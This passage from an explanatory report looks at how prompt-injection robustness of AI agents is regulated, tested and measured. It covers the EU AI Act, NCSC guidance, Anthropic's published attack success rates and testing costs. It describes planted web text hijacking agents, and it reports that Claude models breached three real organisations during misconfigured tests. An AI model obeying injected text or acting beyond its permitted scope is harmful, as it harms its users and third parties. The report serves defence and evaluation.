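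These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the starting date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in one annex to the Act, such as remote biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product safety laws listed in another annex. One stated reason is that the technical standards are late. A system already on the market before its starting date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An ordinary spam filter is unlikely to count as high-risk.

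Article 55 is more specific about testing. It requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, and to conduct and document adversarial testing. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the 2026 amendments did not postpone it. If developers follow a voluntary code of practice, regulators will assume that they comply, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

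Article 55 requires the developer of the model to test for systemic risks, so a company that builds a payment agent on such a model can't assume that anyone has tested the agent. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. also find shortcomings in the wording of Articles 15 and 55, and hope to inform the standards and measurement methods that Article 15 leaves to others.

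### What the UK's cyber security centre advises

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, guidance published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C warns that comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, as Narisetty and colleagues do, may lead developers to expect an equally complete fix. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, because a language model only predicts the next fragment of text. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, it "may not be a good use case for LLMs".

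His main advice is to restrict what the system can do, using safeguards that don't depend on the model. Designers should assume that a successful attacker has direct access to every tool the agent can use. He also likes a rule from an online discussion that, while processing someone's text, a model should have only that person's privileges. Followed strictly, this rule would stop the invented agent from paying invoices at all, since no supplier has the right to move the company's money.

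David C expects designers to understand how an attacker might corrupt their system and what the attacker would want, which amounts to part of a threat model. He prescribes no tests, but he advises buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how their product reduces the risk.

| Text | Binding | Threat model | Adversarial tests | Test method |
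|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's taxonomy | No | Provides the terms for one | Recommended for new defences | Open |
| AI Act, Article 15 | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Names kinds of attack | Not specified | Open |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Since August 2025 | Not specified | Required, with documentation | "State of the art" |
| David C's guidance for the NCSC | No | Recommends knowing the attacker's goals | Not specified | Open |

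A developer could comply with any of these texts without stating how many attempts the attacker had or how often they succeeded.

### What one developer publishes

Some developers now publish such figures anyway in system cards, documents that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 includes an evaluation of the model's resistance to prompt injection. According to the passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

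The Japanese site TechFeed reports that Anthropic developed the benchmark with the security firm Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI. It contains 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they work widely. It replaced an older benchmark that was no longer informative because Claude models had become too good at it.

The next table compares the published rates for several Claude models with the rates expected if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. The Opus 4.5 figures come from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat's account of that model's system card, published in February 2026, and are for an agent that operates a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

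| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The tests differ, so the table can't show how much the models improved from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5. But in every row, as in CAISI's tests, repetition helped the attacker less than independent attempts would, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Someone who deploys an agent therefore can't rely on an average and needs to know which scenarios their own use resembles. For example, all 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 failed in a coding environment, whereas 200 attempts on the graphical interface succeeded 57.1% of the time even with safeguards.

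A low success rate per attempt can also matter more than it seems. Someone who plants text on a popular web page gets one attempt at every agent that reads it. If a million agents read the page and 0.2% of the attempts succeeded, the attacker would hijack 2,000 agents.

### What a reader can check

Figures like these are much more useful than an assurance that a model is robust. A reader can compare models on the same benchmark, see how the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts, and do calculations like the ones above. Customers can also run their own attacks and check whether they succeed more often than the published rate.

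The attacker's strength is harder to judge. If Anthropic used the same 1,130 attacks on every model, the benchmark is good for comparing models but resembles a static test set, and an attacker who adapts to Opus 5 might succeed more often. Outside organisations helped build the benchmark, which gives some reassurance that it isn't too easy, but they may not have checked the results.

Anthropic described a more adaptive test when it released a new version of its browser extension with Opus 4.5. An internal attacker program tried and combined techniques known to work, with 100 attempts in each environment. Anthropic reports that 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with its older safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones. Each figure comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, which would mean 22 to 32 environments if each got all 100. At that scale, a rate of 1.4% is about 31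 to 45 successes. These could all have occurred in one environment, which would mean there is a single weakness to repair, or every environment could have had at least one, which would mean that a patient attacker can get in everywhere. The overall rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, and outsiders can't rerun an internal attacker to find out.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the Opus 5 system card lists no successful attacks on browser agents in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations in which people use the agent, the result would still be compatible with attacks succeeding in up to 2.3% of them. The scenarios were probably not a random sample, so even this limit is uncertain, and "may have solved" overstates the result.

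### What testing costs

The obvious cost is skilled labour. Five professional testers at an assumed $1,000 a day each would cost about $100,000 for a month's work, more than the hypothetical spam filter's failures would cost in 40 years. NIST acknowledges that adversarial testing is often difficult and time-consuming. It also wants researchers to measure accuracy, robustness and other properties together, which adds to the expense.

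Computing costs less, but the 209,160 agent runs that He and colleagues decided against would still cost about $10,500 per defence at five cents each. Proofs can cost far more. NIST notes that formal verification is so expensive that developers in fields such as avionics mainly use it where regulations require it, and that researchers still need to extend it to large models and rapidly changing code.

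Delay also has a cost, because the old technique stays in use. Suppose the company in the malware example is replacing a detector that misses 10% of malicious files with the one that misses 5%. The old detector lets through 500 more files a year, of which 50 get past the other controls and cost $200,000 in total. Three months of extra testing therefore costs the company about $50,000 in infections, in addition to the testers' fees. The testing may still be worth the money if the new detector could have a serious weakness that the old one lacks, but the new detector should be compared with the old one rather than with a perfect one.

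Tests can also do harm. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anyone testing a payment agent should use a simulated bank and block the agent's access to the real one. This makes the test safer but less realistic, so some faults in the connection to the bank may appear only after release.

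### Release with monitoring

Given these costs, a developer might prefer to release early, learn from real attacks and retrain the model when an attack succeeds. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, so a series of failed requests to an agent's tools may warn defenders early. He recommends keeping detailed logs, possibly including all of the model's inputs and outputs.

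Anthropic took a similar approach with its browser extension. It first released the extension as a research preview, with safeguards that its own tests later showed to be weak, and improved them substantially before the wider launch. The published figures do not show whether the company learned how to improve them from real attacks or from its internal tests.

The history of SQL injection gives some support to both sides. According to David C, researchers described the attack in the 1990s, it peaked around 2010, and a decade of break-ins and leaks led to the better methods that have since made it rare on websites. Developers did learn from deployment, but too late to help the people whose data had already leaked. David C fears that prompt injection will cause a similar wave of breaches.

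Monitoring works best when something other than the model limits how much damage an attack can do before anyone notices it. If the payment agent can send at most $500 a day and an accountant checks its payments once a month, the worst possible loss is about $15,000. Daily checks reduce it to about $500. The company can rely on these figures without knowing how often attacks succeed, provided that the code enforcing the cap works and the accountant recognises a false payment. It could start with a low cap and raise it as evidence accumulates.

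Nobody can cap the harm from a leaked medical record. Even with a perfect log of the leak, the hospital can only work out whom to notify. An agent should not have access to such records until there is strong evidence that it is secure.
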